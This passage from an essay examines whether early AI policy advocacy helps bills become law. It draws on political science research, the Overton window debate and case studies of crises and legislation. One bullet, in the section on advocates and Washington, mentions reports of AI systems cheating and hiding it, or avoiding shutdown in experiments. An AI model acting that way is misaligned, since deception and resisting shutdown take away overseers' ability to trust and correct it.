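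Several political scientists have tried to make the multiple streams framework easier to test. Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer (2015) derived hypotheses that evidence could contradict. Cairney and Zahariadis proposed indicators for each stream, including whether a proposal has acceptable costs, fits the national mood and faces little organised opposition. They would also measure how long a policy window lasts and how persistent and well connected its policy entrepreneurs are. A researcher could score current AI bills on these indicators and compare the scores with which bills pass by 2028.

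Treating the streams as independent is also a problem. Herweg and colleagues defend this assumption as a simplification and accept that it won't hold in every case. It looks particularly doubtful for AI. Signé cites research describing large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" that define the problem, offer the solution and lobby for it. A company that does all three has less need to wait for the streams to meet.

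Kingdon's account is therefore better as a checklist than as evidence that early advocacy works. Advocates can use it to check whether an audit bill is practical, affordable and attached to a problem that people care about. But the number of studies citing Kingdon is little help in estimating how much two years of meetings raise the chance of enactment.

### The Overton window

The Overton window is the range of policies that people treat as respectable at a given time. It is named after Joseph Overton, who worked at a free-market think tank in Michigan. Softening up mostly adapts a proposal to what legislators will accept, whereas people who talk about moving the window usually want to change what legislators will accept. Some of them recommend demanding more than can pass, in the hope that moderate proposals will look reasonable by comparison.

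Holly Elmore, who organises PauseAI US, a group campaigning to halt the development of more powerful AI, argues for trying to shift the Overton window. Her *Overton window shift amnesia* (2026) describes ideas moving from unthinkable to radical, then to acceptable and finally to mandatory. Her main example is gay marriage, which almost no older person she knew supported in 2000. She thinks people forget such changes because they judge themselves against the culture around them and assume they were always slightly ahead of it, so they underestimate how far opinion could move next.

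Elmore thinks the same thing is happening with a pause. When she began organising, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her that a pause was nearly impossible and that extinction risk was too weird for a mass movement. About three years later, former senator Mitt Romney was calling extinction risk from AI the most urgent national priority. The White House had also used export controls to cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable model, a step Elmore counts as a partial pause.

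These examples are good evidence that confident claims about what is politically impossible can go out of date quickly. They are much weaker evidence that demands for a pause caused the change, because AI systems also became far more capable in those three years. The gay marriage example supports a slightly different claim from the one about moderate proposals, because campaigners eventually won marriage itself, rather than just making civil unions look moderate.

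Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, argued in an online discussion in 2024 that AI safety advocates relied too much on the image of a window, which makes it hard to imagine that pushing for a radical policy could make things worse. He argued that policymakers have little time, so they judge proposals partly by whether the people behind them seem credible and whether others agree. A radical demand can therefore make both its supporters and their more moderate allies look unreasonable. His example was a 2023 article in *Time* in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike. Levin said that mentions of "bombing datacenters" sometimes made milder ideas look sensible, but that people often used the phrase to argue that those worried about AI were not worth listening to.

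Levin preferred a "ratchet", in which advocates win small changes that are hard to reverse and make the next step easier. He cited the reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which gave a government office the authority to collect information about frontier models and experience in doing so. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which made it a poor example. Statutes are harder to undo than executive orders, but legislatures can reverse themselves too, as Colorado's did when it replaced its 2024 AI law.

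Levin also made an exception for very short timelines. If there is no time to build on small wins, he thought it better to take even a 2% chance on a policy that would work. In 2024 he treated timelines of about three years as extreme. Lifland and colleagues now expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027, so if they are right, Levin's argument would favour asking for more. Doing so could still discredit allies, but their loss of credibility would affect fewer later bills.

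Other participants doubted that radical ideas were what put policymakers off. Akash Wasil, another AI policy advocate, had asked roughly 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them in meetings, and none complained that visitors' ideas were too radical. One complaint was that visitors didn't understand why something couldn't happen, for example because a particular committee had to approve it. But policymakers may not tell an advocate that they have stopped taking his fellow advocates seriously.

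### Experiments on radical flanks

Social scientists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments that tested whether radical flanks help moderates. The experiments had 2,772 participants in total, and one was about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The experiments varied how radical the other group was but kept the moderate group's characteristics the same.

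Participants supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with it more. A radical agenda did not produce this effect. This is evidence against the theory that asking for more helps moderates, because a peaceful campaign for a total pause on AI combines a radical agenda with ordinary tactics.

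Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) reported six experiments in which people supported a movement less when its protesters acted in more extreme ways. So radical tactics can help a moderate group while making the wider movement less popular.

Some evidence also comes from a real campaign. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,415 people in Britain, taken before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. The survey had no comparison group that missed the protests, so other news could explain part of the increase.

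All of these studies measured what members of the public thought of activist groups. A senator deciding on an audit bill also consults staff, party leaders and lobbyists, and may react quite differently. The experiments give little support for demanding a pause as a way to help audits pass, though people who want a pause for its own sake have other reasons to ask for one.

### Did advocates change minds in Washington, or did AI?

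Advocates can also try to manage the window by asking for less than they believe is necessary. The essay *You Aren't in Charge of the Overton Window* criticises people who make a weaker claim now so they can make the real one later. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a similar complaint in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks people in AI policy who fear extinction should say so plainly, because listeners notice when a modest request doesn't match the stated danger.

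Some of Soares's evidence came from a dinner in late 2024. Other guests raised limited worries, such as AI helping Iran with nuclear material. An elected official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years. Soares also described responses to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. They asked about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five gave strong praise. But most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would endorse it publicly. This suggests that officials were more worried than they appeared, but not yet willing to take a public position.

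Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, challenged Soares in the comments. Shlegeris thought the Overton window in Washington had moved almost entirely because AI had become more capable, which made people more receptive to arguments about AI risk and more willing to admit that they sympathised.

Soares agreed that this was part of the explanation but gave three reasons to think it was a smaller part:

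- Congressional staff had already been receptive when he started meeting them in summer 2023, and the dinner took place before the release of OpenAI's o3 and before DeepSeek's models attracted wide attention.
- Stories about AI systems cheating and hiding it, or avoiding shutdown in experiments, seemed to persuade people at least as much as improvements in capability.
- Advocates had spent years showing demonstrations and arguments to members of Congress, and he guessed that the bluntest ones had done the most.

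The dates are weaker evidence than they seem because officials had already seen ChatGPT and GPT-4 by summer 2023, so capability gains could explain their interest even then. The stories about cheating depend both on a model being capable enough to cheat in an interesting way and on someone telling a congressional office about it. A friend of Soares who helped draft SB 1047, California's failed AI safety bill, said that blunt talk working in 2025 didn't mean it would have worked in 2023. In the end, Shlegeris agreed with some of Soares's points, rejected others and was unsure about the rest.

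A better test would compare congressional offices that advocates had briefed with similar offices they had not briefed. If both groups shifted their positions by the same amount, Shlegeris's explanation would look stronger. The comparison would still be imperfect, because staff talk to each other and advocates tend to visit offices that are already interested.

The Hugging Face hack is a fairly clear case of AI itself changing public discussion. Leong (2026), in *What should the EA community be doing now*, thought the hack had opened the Overton window wide. One reader replied that it was the first AI development his mother had heard of, but another saw people on Reddit dismissing it as marketing. Leong warned that the opening might not last, since the one after ChatGPT's launch hadn't.

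If Shlegeris is mostly right, advocates can expect attention to grow as AI improves, and they should spend their early effort on proposals and relationships that will be useful then. If Soares is mostly right, waiting for attention is a mistake, because advocates are producing much of it. Under either view, someone still has to persuade worried officials to sponsor particular bills.

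## Do laws usually come from proposals made years earlier?

If Kingdon was right that ideas need years of softening up, most new laws should contain proposals that legislators had seen before. Political scientists test this in Congress by either starting from a law and searching for earlier bills with the same provisions, or following a set of bills to see which pass. Searches that start from laws suggest that most provisions come from an earlier bill, but usually one no more than a few years old. Researchers who followed bills found that most proposals disappear quickly, and that bills do somewhat worse when their sponsors keep reintroducing them. Neither method directly shows whether starting early helps.

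### Matching the wording of laws to earlier bills

Text reuse is a research method that traces wording from earlier bills into later bills and laws, much as plagiarism software compares essays. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2015) applied it to the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare), a 906-page health care law. The bill's official history is little help in tracing the law's origins, because the bill began as a short measure on mortgages for military personnel and the Senate replaced its text with health care reform.

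Wilkerson and colleagues split every published version of the 11,081 bills of the 2009–10 Congress into 119,704 sections. A program picked out pairs of sections that shared at least five sequences of ten words, then scored each pair with an algorithm that biologists use to compare genes. The algorithm adds two points for each matching character and subtracts points for mismatches and gaps, so it can still recognise a provision that someone has edited. To decide what score should count as a match, the researchers and an assistant read 3,400 pairs of passages and marked the ones that gave someone the same legal power or duty, which were only about 16% of the total. Many of the other pairs were boilerplate, such as standard clauses that require a report or set up a commission.

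In tests, this method found 97% of the real matches, but about a third of the matches it reported were wrong. The researchers then improved their filter for boilerplate, so the final error rate was probably lower.

Of the Act's 432 substantive sections, 312 (72%) matched a section of an earlier bill. The matches came from 204 bills, only four of which became law on their own.

But the 72% figure overstates how much of the Act came from older proposals. The 204 bills include four large drafts of the Act that committees and party leaders wrote while working on health care reform, and the Act naturally resembles them. Only 124 sections, or 29%, matched bills published before the first of these drafts. The comparison also covered only one Congress, so none of the matching bills could be more than a year old.

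The researchers read about some provisions and found that they had longer histories. Carolyn Maloney, a Democratic representative, had worked over several Congresses on a bill for nursing mothers, and the Act gave them break time at work. The requirement to buy health insurance first appeared in Congress in Republican bills in 1993. Charles Grassley, a Republican senator, had worked on nursing homes since he chaired the Senate's committee on ageing in the late 1990s.

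Grassley's provisions are an example of what advocates hope early work will achieve. Democratic leaders kept his language in the Act even after he announced that he would not support it. Wilkerson and colleagues think the leaders did so because the proposal made sense and several Congresses had already vetted it. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* adds that members of both parties had worked on the proposal in committee for years, and that the Act gave them a chance to pass it.

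Shared wording still can't prove that an earlier bill caused a later provision. Two offices may have copied the same outside draft, or allies may have introduced identical bills on the same day. A search limited to bills would also miss drafts that no member introduced, such as CAIP's published model legislation. Wilkerson and colleagues suggest using the method on interest groups' drafts too, so someone could compare CAIP's text with the AI bills of 2026. Copied sentences would be much better evidence of influence than a shared interest in audits.

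### How old are the ideas in major laws?

In *The (Sometimes Untraceable) Origins of Policy Ideas in Congress* (2025), the political scientist Jeremy Gelman searched much further back, tracing each policy idea in seven landmark laws to the first version proposed in Congress. Ideas that had already been around for a while were usually only a few years old. Members had put the laws together in very different ways, so there was no typical process.

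In a Roll Call interview, *Where do ‘untraceable’ laws come from* (2025), Gelman said he had searched back to 1993 and found no earlier bill matching about 15% of sections. Someone had written these behind closed doors and added them near the end. He described most of the ideas as pretty new, and said that members who know something is going to happen act on it.

A provision that comes from an earlier bill may be only months old. *The Network of Proposed Bills in Congress Reveals both Productivity and Idleness* (Ryan, Sokhey and Wojcik) describes a case from 2001, when Congress was considering whether to extend a ban on internet taxes. Senators introduced seven bills and House members three. A House subcommittee combined large parts of two of them, and the president signed the result in November. The oldest of the ten bills dated from February. A text-reuse study would find plenty of earlier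 sources for this law, but the sponsors of those bills were responding to a decision Congress was about to make.

Gelman's results are evidence against the strong claim that major laws mostly consist of proposals from a decade or more earlier. They are weaker evidence against Kingdon's view, which was about ideas rather than statutory wording. If specialists discuss an idea for twenty years and a congressional office then drafts it from scratch, a text search will date the idea to the new draft. Seven laws are also a small sample, and Gelman chose them for their importance.

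In his book of case studies, as summarised by Kirkus Reviews, the political scientist Nelson Polsby divided new policies into "acute" and "incubated" ones. An acute policy comes from people close to the agencies responsible for it. They mostly agree and consider few alternatives, so the government adopts it quickly, as it did the Truman Doctrine. Incubated policies come from people further from power, who spend years researching and arguing over the alternatives. Polsby's examples of these included Medicare and the Peace Corps.

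The reviewer objected to the Peace Corps example. After John F. Kennedy mentioned the idea in a campaign speech at the University of Michigan and noticed that students liked it, the government soon set it up. Polsby could call it incubated only by tracing it to much older ideas about national service. An AI audit law would raise the same difficulty. If Congress passed one in 2027, the idea would be two years old counting from CAIP's revised bill, or decades old counting from government audits of airlines.

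If "a few years" is typical, advocates who wrote AI bills in 2024 or 2025 started early enough to influence a law in 2027, and they would not have needed to start in 2015. This is consistent with most of Green-Lowe's argument, since he was asking for work to start a few years ahead. But some of the provisions in the laws Gelman studied were probably even more recent, which suggests that people who start late can also succeed if they notice that Congress is about to act.

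### Following proposals forward

Studies that start with enacted laws leave out ideas that failed. Burstein, Froese and Bauldry (2005), in *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, criticised other researchers for concentrating on enacted bills and on controversial or important ones. They took a stratified random sample of 60 proposals from the 1989–90 Congress, dividing the proposals into groups and sampling at random from each. They counted identical or nearly identical bills as one proposal, even if members introduced them in different Congresses. To measure support, they counted sponsors and cosponsors (members who formally add their names to someone else's bill).

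The proposals were generally on the agenda for only a short time. Most ideas in Congress therefore don't get the long softening up that Kingdon described, at least not as bills. But the strict definition probably makes proposals look shorter-lived than they are, because it counts a substantially revised bill as a new proposal, and revision is part of softening up.

*The Legislative Recycling Bin* (González-Aller, 2018), a much larger study, analysed 105,636 House bills from 1979 to 2015 to see whether reintroduced bills do better. It counted a bill as recycled if the same member had introduced one with the same title before. It estimated how recycling was related to success at three stages, adjusting for factors including the sponsor's party, seniority and committee posts, the bill's importance and its number of cosponsors. The coefficients imply the following changes in a bill's odds.

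| Stage | Bills in the comparison | Change in odds with each repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Committee sends the bill to the House | 105,636 | 11% lower |
| House passes the bill | 105,636 | 16% lower |
| Bill becomes law after passing the House | 10,378 | 15% lower |

These effects are fairly small. A bill with a 10% chance of getting out of committee on its first attempt would have about a 9% chance on its second. But if legislators simply warmed to a bill each time they saw it, we would expect its chances to rise.

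González-Aller's method would miss many cases in which an old idea passed in another member's bill. In the 1960s, Senator Abraham Ribicoff introduced a car safety bill that stalled in committee despite having 12 cosponsors. According to LegBranch, the committee's chair, Warren Magnuson, introduced his own bill early the next year with much of Ribicoff's language in it, and that bill became law in 1966. Representative Sheila Jackson Lee sponsored 41 bills in 2007–08, and none of them passed. Yet Eatough and Preece (2024), in *Crediting Invisible Work*, found that text from her bills was included in other members' bills three times, and two of those bills became law.

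González-Aller also describes a case in which persistence helped a bill pass. Between 1996 and 2008, members of Congress introduced more than twenty bills to make health insurers cover mental health care. By early 2008, both chambers had passed versions of the proposal. That autumn, party leaders added the bank rescue package, which the House had just rejected, to the House's mental health bill. Supporters of the mental health bill then lobbied 51 representatives who had cosponsored it but voted against the rescue. Without the years spent gathering supporters, the leaders would have had no popular bill to use.

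Members of Congress introduced the Health Equity and Accountability Act eight times between 2003 and 2018, and it died in committee each time. Its supporters kept trying for longer than the twelve years spent on the mental health law, so studying only the law that passed could lead someone to give persistence too much credit.

### Which failed bills come back?

*Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025) identified reintroduced House bills from 2003 to 2023 by their reused text. It found that members were more likely to reintroduce a bill that had more cosponsors, especially if the cosponsors had joined early or sat on the committee responsible for it. Members were also more likely to reintroduce bills that had attracted public or media attention. An earlier version, *Getting Support from your Colleagues* (2025), covered bills up to 2019 and found that sponsors gave extra weight to support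 from their own party.

This gives advocates a reason to collect cosponsors even for a bill that is about to fail. But it isn't clear how much the added cosponsors would improve its chances of being reintroduced. Members may cosponsor a bill because it is popular or well written, in which case its sponsor might have reintroduced it anyway. If the pattern holds for AI, the bills that attracted the most press coverage in 2026 are good candidates to reappear in January 2027, but this is little help in predicting which of them will become law.

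In *The Deaths of Ideas in Congress*, Gelman (2024) studied why members eventually stop introducing most proposals. Ideas disappeared more often when their sponsors left Congress, but he did not find a similar pattern when policy windows closed and conditions for passing laws got worse. Losing a sponsor therefore seems to be a greater danger to a proposal than a bad political climate.

Between 1979 and 1987, Samuel Stratton, a Democrat from New York, introduced a bill in four Congresses to give candidates free radio and television time. The 1987–88 Congress was Stratton's last, and González-Aller's data contain no later version of the bill. Sometimes another member takes over a bill. When Walter Capps of California died nine months into his first term, his wife Lois won his seat and reintroduced his bill to end a Medicare waiting period for people with the nerve disease ALS. An advocacy group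 that starts years early should probably find more than one member who cares about its bill.

Gelman also found that proposals designed to pass were less likely to persist from one Congress to the next, especially when their sponsors were experts or had power over the agenda. A member who wants a law has good reason to rewrite or abandon a bill that failed, while one who wants to show voters a position can introduce the same text for decades.

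Members of Congress often use bills to win support at elections, and design some of them to fail, as Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz (2023) point out in *Pivots or Partisans?*. They estimated how moderate or partisan 1,007 bills were, including bills that died in committee, from five Congresses between 2007 and early 2017. Moderate bills got further in the legislative process, and the most effective lawmakers introduced bills closer to the chamber's political center than they would have liked. If a bill is repeatedly reintroduced without changes, its sponsor may have decided not to moderate it to improve its chances.

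### Why these results can all be true

Suppose that members introduce 1,000 bills in one Congress. In this invented example, 700 repeat proposals from earlier Congresses and 300 are new.

| | Old proposals | New proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | 700 | 300 |
| Became law | 21 | 12 |
| Failed | 679 | 288 |
| Share that became law | 3% | 4% |

Of the 33 laws, 21 (64%) came from proposals made years earlier. Old proposals produced most of the laws only because there were more of them than new ones. They were slightly less likely to pass than new proposals, and 97% of them failed, so the 64% is not evidence that Congress favours proposals it has seen before.

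This is the selection problem with working backwards from laws. Even if a researcher traced every provision perfectly, the old proposals that failed would still be missing. To learn whether older proposals are more likely to pass, a researcher needs the success rates in the bottom row, which can't be calculated from laws alone.

Following bills forward from their introduction captures the missing failures but creates two other problems. It counts bills that their sponsors never expected to pass, which may be especially common among bills that are reintroduced repeatedly. Easy bills also tend to pass early, so later attempts include a larger share of hard bills than first attempts do. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 new bills are easy, with a 50% chance of passing in each Congress, and 900 are hard, with a 1% chance. Sponsors reintroduce every bill that fails.

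| | Easy bills passed | Hard bills passed | All bills passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Congress | 50 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 5.9% |
| Second Congress, same chances | 25 of 50 | 9 of 891 | 3.6% |
| Second Congress, hard bills twice as likely to pass | 25 of 50 | 18 of 891 | 4.6% |

In the second row, recycled bills pass less often than new ones, even though reintroduction has not hurt any of them. In the third row, a second attempt doubles a hard bill's chances, yet recycled bills still pass less often than new ones. A result like González-Aller's could therefore appear even if persistence helped. She adjusted for several differences between bills, but nothing in her data fully measures how hard a bill is to pass. Sponsors also tend to reintroduce bills with more cosponsors, which biases the comparison in the other direction. Nobody seems to have measured which bias is larger.

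Her figures also describe a single attempt, whereas advocates usually care about whether a bill ever passes. If a bill has a 3% chance on its first attempt, and its odds fall by 15% with each repeat, its chance of passing at least once in four Congresses is about 9%. Reintroducing a bill can therefore be worthwhile even if a regression links repetition to lower odds on each attempt. But four Congresses take eight years, which would be a serious problem for anyone who accepts forecasts that superhuman AI researchers will arrive in 2027.

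### How could someone test the effect of starting early?

A proper test would compare similar proposals whose advocates started at different times. It would include only proposals that their sponsors wanted to pass. Researchers would follow every proposal to the same date and count it as a success even if it became law as part of another bill.

A coalition could test whether starting early helps by drafting many provisions, promoting a random half of them in this Congress and holding the rest until the next one. Choosing at random would keep the coalition from starting early on the provisions that were easiest to pass. Few advocates would agree to this, and there are far too few serious AI proposals anyway. If 2% of the late starters and 3% of the early starters eventually became law, researchers would need about 3,800 proposals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

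Unexpected departures from Congress might provide a more realistic test. When a member dies in office, work on that member's bills often stops for reasons unrelated to the bills' merits. Researchers could compare those bills with similar ones whose sponsors stayed, to see which were more likely to become law when Congress returned to the subject years later. The test would still be imperfect, because a sponsor's death removes both some early promotion and the person most likely to push the idea later.

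It would be easier to keep a complete record of AI proposals, including those that fail. In *Breaking Gridlock*, Volden and Wiseman (2011) similarly examined every health proposal that House members introduced from 1973 to 2002, whereas most scholars had studied major reforms one at a time. The AI record could include when advocates first promoted each proposal, how many offices they briefed and how hard experts expected it to be to pass. Researchers would need to write down the experts' judgements before anyone knew the results, because bills that have passed tend to seem inevitable. January 2027 would be a good time to start, when sponsors will be deciding which lapsed AI bills to reintroduce.

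## Does a prepared proposal need a crisis to pass?

Supporters of insurance coverage for mental health care worked on their bill for twelve years, and it became law in October 2008 attached to a bank rescue. In the 1982 preface to his book *Capitalism and Freedom*, quoted in *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023), the economist Milton Friedman wrote that only a crisis, "actual or perceived", produces real change. When one comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He therefore wanted people like himself to develop alternatives to existing policy and keep them available until politicians needed them.

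Friedman claimed that big changes require a crisis, and that existing proposals shape what governments do during one. The history of US legislation supports the second claim fairly well. The first is too strong, because Congress has passed important laws without a sudden crisis. Even a finished proposal does not always pass during a crisis.

### Preparing and then holding back

*The Milton Friedman Model of Policy Change*, an essay from early 2025, applies Friedman's view to AI and argues that he was about 90% right. Congressional staff are easier to meet than newcomers to Washington often expect, and they often agree with what they hear, but then nothing happens. The essay's explanation is that so many people can block a federal policy that nobody wants to start work on one until an event forces everyone to make time for the issue.

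The essay also warns that asking too early can damage an advocate's credibility. Policymakers don't mind hearing strange opinions, and many will share their own. But if an advocate asks them to push for a radical law in ordinary times, they conclude that the advocate doesn't understand how such laws pass and is "not serious". They remain friendly but ignore the advocate's later suggestions.

So the essay advises people who want radical change to work out which crises might surprise policymakers, publish their predictions and write usable proposals. It also advises them to let weak opportunities pass and wait for a good enough crisis, when they can point out that they predicted it and hand over a binder of proposals.

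In *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, the Substack writer gabsherm puts more weight on building trust before a crisis. Members of Congress turn to their own staff before outside experts, so an advocate needs to have known those staff for years by the time the crisis comes. Proposals should be short enough to start a negotiation, and staff should already have seen them. In gabsherm's view, AI safety groups have produced plenty of proposals but have not put themselves in a position to get them used.

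Much of this is compatible with Green-Lowe's recommendations. He also wanted finished drafts and regular meetings with congressional offices. The disagreement is about whether to campaign for a strong law while Congress is unwilling to pass one.

One reader of the Friedman essay objected to its argument, pointing out that the Trump administration had made many changes outside the Overton window without any obvious crisis. Another thought policymakers are usually comfortable with advocates who admit they are trying to shift opinion slowly, as the conservative legal movement did. If so, early advocacy would be less risky than the essay suggests, provided that advocates are open about how long they expect it to take.

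A crisis might not come before it is too late, which seems like a serious problem for AI. Automation could eliminate jobs gradually across thousands of companies, without any single event for newspapers to cover. A company could also release a dangerous system as an ordinary product. Petridou, Sparf and colleagues distinguish "fast-burning" crises from "creeping" ones in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change* (2024), and note that calling something a crisis is itself a political act. An advocate who waits for a crisis may therefore have to persuade people that one is happening.

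By gabsherm's count, more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists work on AI, and many of their employers will have proposals ready, as advocates will.

In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at a British think tank, suggests drafting regulation that cannot pass today, in case an incident makes governments more interested. In the meantime, she wants people to keep making the case for AI safety and to pursue policies that governments already have reasons to like, such as better monitoring of AI capabilities. She doubts that one organisation could do all of this and would divide the work among several.

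### Why similar disasters have different effects

The political scientist Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that is harmful or reveals a risk of greater harm (quoted in Petridou and colleagues). The harm falls on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn about the event at about the same time. A reactor accident would fit this definition, unlike a slow rise in unemployment.

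In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied the aftermath of natural disasters and industrial accidents. Most of these events changed which issues dominated discussion of the subject, and could also lead interest groups to mobilise. The effects depended partly on the event and on who was already working on the problem.

A disaster draws attention, but someone has to turn that attention into demand for a particular policy. Birkland's 1997 book *After Disaster* shows this by comparing earthquakes and hurricanes. Seismologists and engineers had formed an organised community that could use an earthquake to argue for research and safer construction. No comparable group existed for hurricanes in the period he studied, and discussion in Congress tended to focus on relief money.

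Birkland found that after a focusing event, some groups try to expand the issue while others try to contain it. After an AI incident, for example, the company responsible might try to contain the issue by blaming a configuration error that it has already fixed. The better-organised side has an advantage, and having a draft ready is only part of being organised.

Petridou and colleagues add that nobody can know in advance whether an event will substantially affect the political agenda. This makes it hard to follow the advice to let weak opportunities go. An advocate might ignore an incident that seems minor, and Congress might then start writing a bill about it.

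### From a commission's draft to a cybersecurity law

The 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks is probably the best-documented recent case of a proposal that existed before its crisis. Congress set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the defence act for 2019 to recommend a strategy against major cyberattacks. Two sitting members of Congress, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, co-chaired the commission, which published 82 recommendations in March 2020.

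The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's staff then did much of what the Friedman essay advises. The commission's *Legislative Proposals* (July 2020) contains 54 pieces of draft legislation, which the staff gave to the relevant congressional committees. One draft, about four pages long, is titled "Pass a National Cyber Incident Reporting Law".

In December 2020, investigators revealed that hackers had broken into US government agencies and companies through software made by SolarWinds. Victims often had no duty to tell the government about such attacks, so the incident was a good argument for a reporting law. By the following May, the Heritage Foundation (2021) was calling the commission's recommendations a commendable starting point for legislation.

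The proposal still failed on its first serious attempt. In September 2021 the House passed a defence bill that included a version by Representative Yvette Clarke, but the final text, agreed that December, left it out. According to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers, Industry Stunned Incident Reporting Cut From NDAA*, the proposal had support from both parties in both chambers and from some of the industry, but senators had disagreed over how to handle amendments to the defence bill. Clarke and the committee chair, Bennie Thompson, said that "the clock ran out" and blamed Senate Republican leaders for the delay.

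Three months later Congress added incident reporting to a large spending bill, which President Biden signed on 15 March 2022. According to Holland & Knight's *Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements for Critical Infrastructure Sectors Signed into Law* (2022), operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, must report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24.

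It is hard to say how much of this law came from the commission. gabsherm thinks it drew heavily on the commission's recommendations, but Hunton's *Cyber Incident Reporting Language in Omnibus Bill Headed to President Biden's Desk* (2022) describes the text as a hybrid of earlier House and Senate bills, with some new language. Those bills may have borrowed from the commission's draft, and comparing the wording could show whether they did.

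Other crises besides SolarWinds were also involved. A ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supply route, in May 2021. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and the Senate unanimously passed its own cybersecurity bill within a week. If the law had passed in December 2021, people would probably have credited it entirely to SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline.

The commission's other drafts are useful for comparison because the same staff wrote them at the same time. One draft, to create a National Cyber Director in the White House, was among the commission's most prominent proposals, and it got through Congress without the crisis. Both chambers passed it as part of the defence act for 2021 in the week before SolarWinds became public. President Trump vetoed the act for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode him.

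Other drafts did not pass even with a crisis. The commission's staff had written provisions on the liability of companies that assemble final technology products, and a national privacy law. Congress included neither proposal in the 2022 law, although SolarWinds was a failure of a commercial software supplier and should have made liability seem especially relevant. A duty to report attacks was much cheaper for companies than the risk of being sued over them. Differences in cost and opposition probably explain which proposals passed better than differences in preparation do.

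### The bank rescue and the PATRIOT Act

Congress acted much faster after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Treasury officials had already done some of the planning in April, in a memo about what to do if the banking system began to collapse, often called the "break the glass" plan. Their main option was for the government to buy up to $500 billion of mortgage-related assets from banks.

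Days after Lehman failed, the Treasury sent Congress a bill of about three pages that asked for $700 billion to buy such assets. gabsherm says the pre-crisis plan was three pages long, but seems to confuse the April memo with the September bill. The House rejected an expanded version on 29 September, and President Bush signed a revised one on 3 October, 18 days after Lehman failed.

The early plan influenced what the Treasury asked for. The Friedman essay quotes Timothy Geithner, who then ran the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, as saying "plan beats no plan". But Congress added oversight, limits on executive pay and conditions on releasing the money. Within two weeks of the signing, the Treasury had decided to spend the first $250 billion on shares in banks instead of mortgage assets. The April memo had considered this only as an alternative. The draft that started the negotiation therefore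 wasn't a very good guide to what the government did.

The memo also probably didn't make the rescue more likely to pass. Falling markets convinced Congress that it had to act, and the Treasury had enough staff to write a plan in a few days if it needed to.

The USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers, became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Justice Department had a draft ready about a week after the attacks, partly because officials had wanted some of these powers for years. gabsherm describes older proposals as the backbone of the Act.

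Some of these proposals had already been through one crisis. After a bomber killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, the Clinton administration asked for broader wiretapping powers. Congress passed an antiterrorism law the following year but left out most of those powers because civil libertarians and conservatives who distrusted federal agencies objected. The proposals had changed little by 2001, but the September 11 attacks were far larger and made them much harder to oppose. Even then, Congress set many of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005 unless it renewed them.

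gabsherm points out that in all three cases the laws came from relationships inside government. The Treasury and the Justice Department wrote their own drafts and could get a hearing whenever they wanted. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission was closer to an outside group, but Congress had created it and two members led it. None of these cases tells us much about how Congress would treat a binder from an organisation such as CAIP, which had two lobbyists and no formal role. An outside group might do better to get its proposals adopted by a committee, agency or commission first, so that they are already inside government when the crisis comes.

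### When a crisis meets a ready proposal and nothing passes

On 14 December 2012, a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Gun control groups already had a proposal that lawmakers understood well. Federal law required licensed dealers to check buyers' backgrounds, and the groups wanted to extend those checks to private sales at gun shows and online. The Senate had passed a version for gun shows in 1999, after the Columbine school shooting, but it never became law.

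Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, both had high ratings from the gun lobby. They wrote a compromise amendment on background checks that exempted sales between friends and relatives. Polls found that roughly nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. But in April 2013 the amendment received 54 votes to 46, six short of the 60 it needed.

This case had nearly everything the prepare-and-wait strategy requires. The shooting was shocking and closely related to gun control, although the proposed checks would not have stopped this gunman, who used his mother's guns. The proposal was well over a decade old and had sponsors from both parties. But the National Rifle Association and its allies were also prepared, and many senators came from states where voting for gun control was politically dangerous.

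Several states did pass gun laws, New York about a month after the shooting and Colorado, Connecticut and Maryland later in 2013. The shooting led to laws in states where supporters already had enough votes, but not in Congress, where 46 senators could block a bill. Advocates of an AI proposal may therefore benefit from preparing drafts for states as well as for Congress.

### Laws without a sudden crisis

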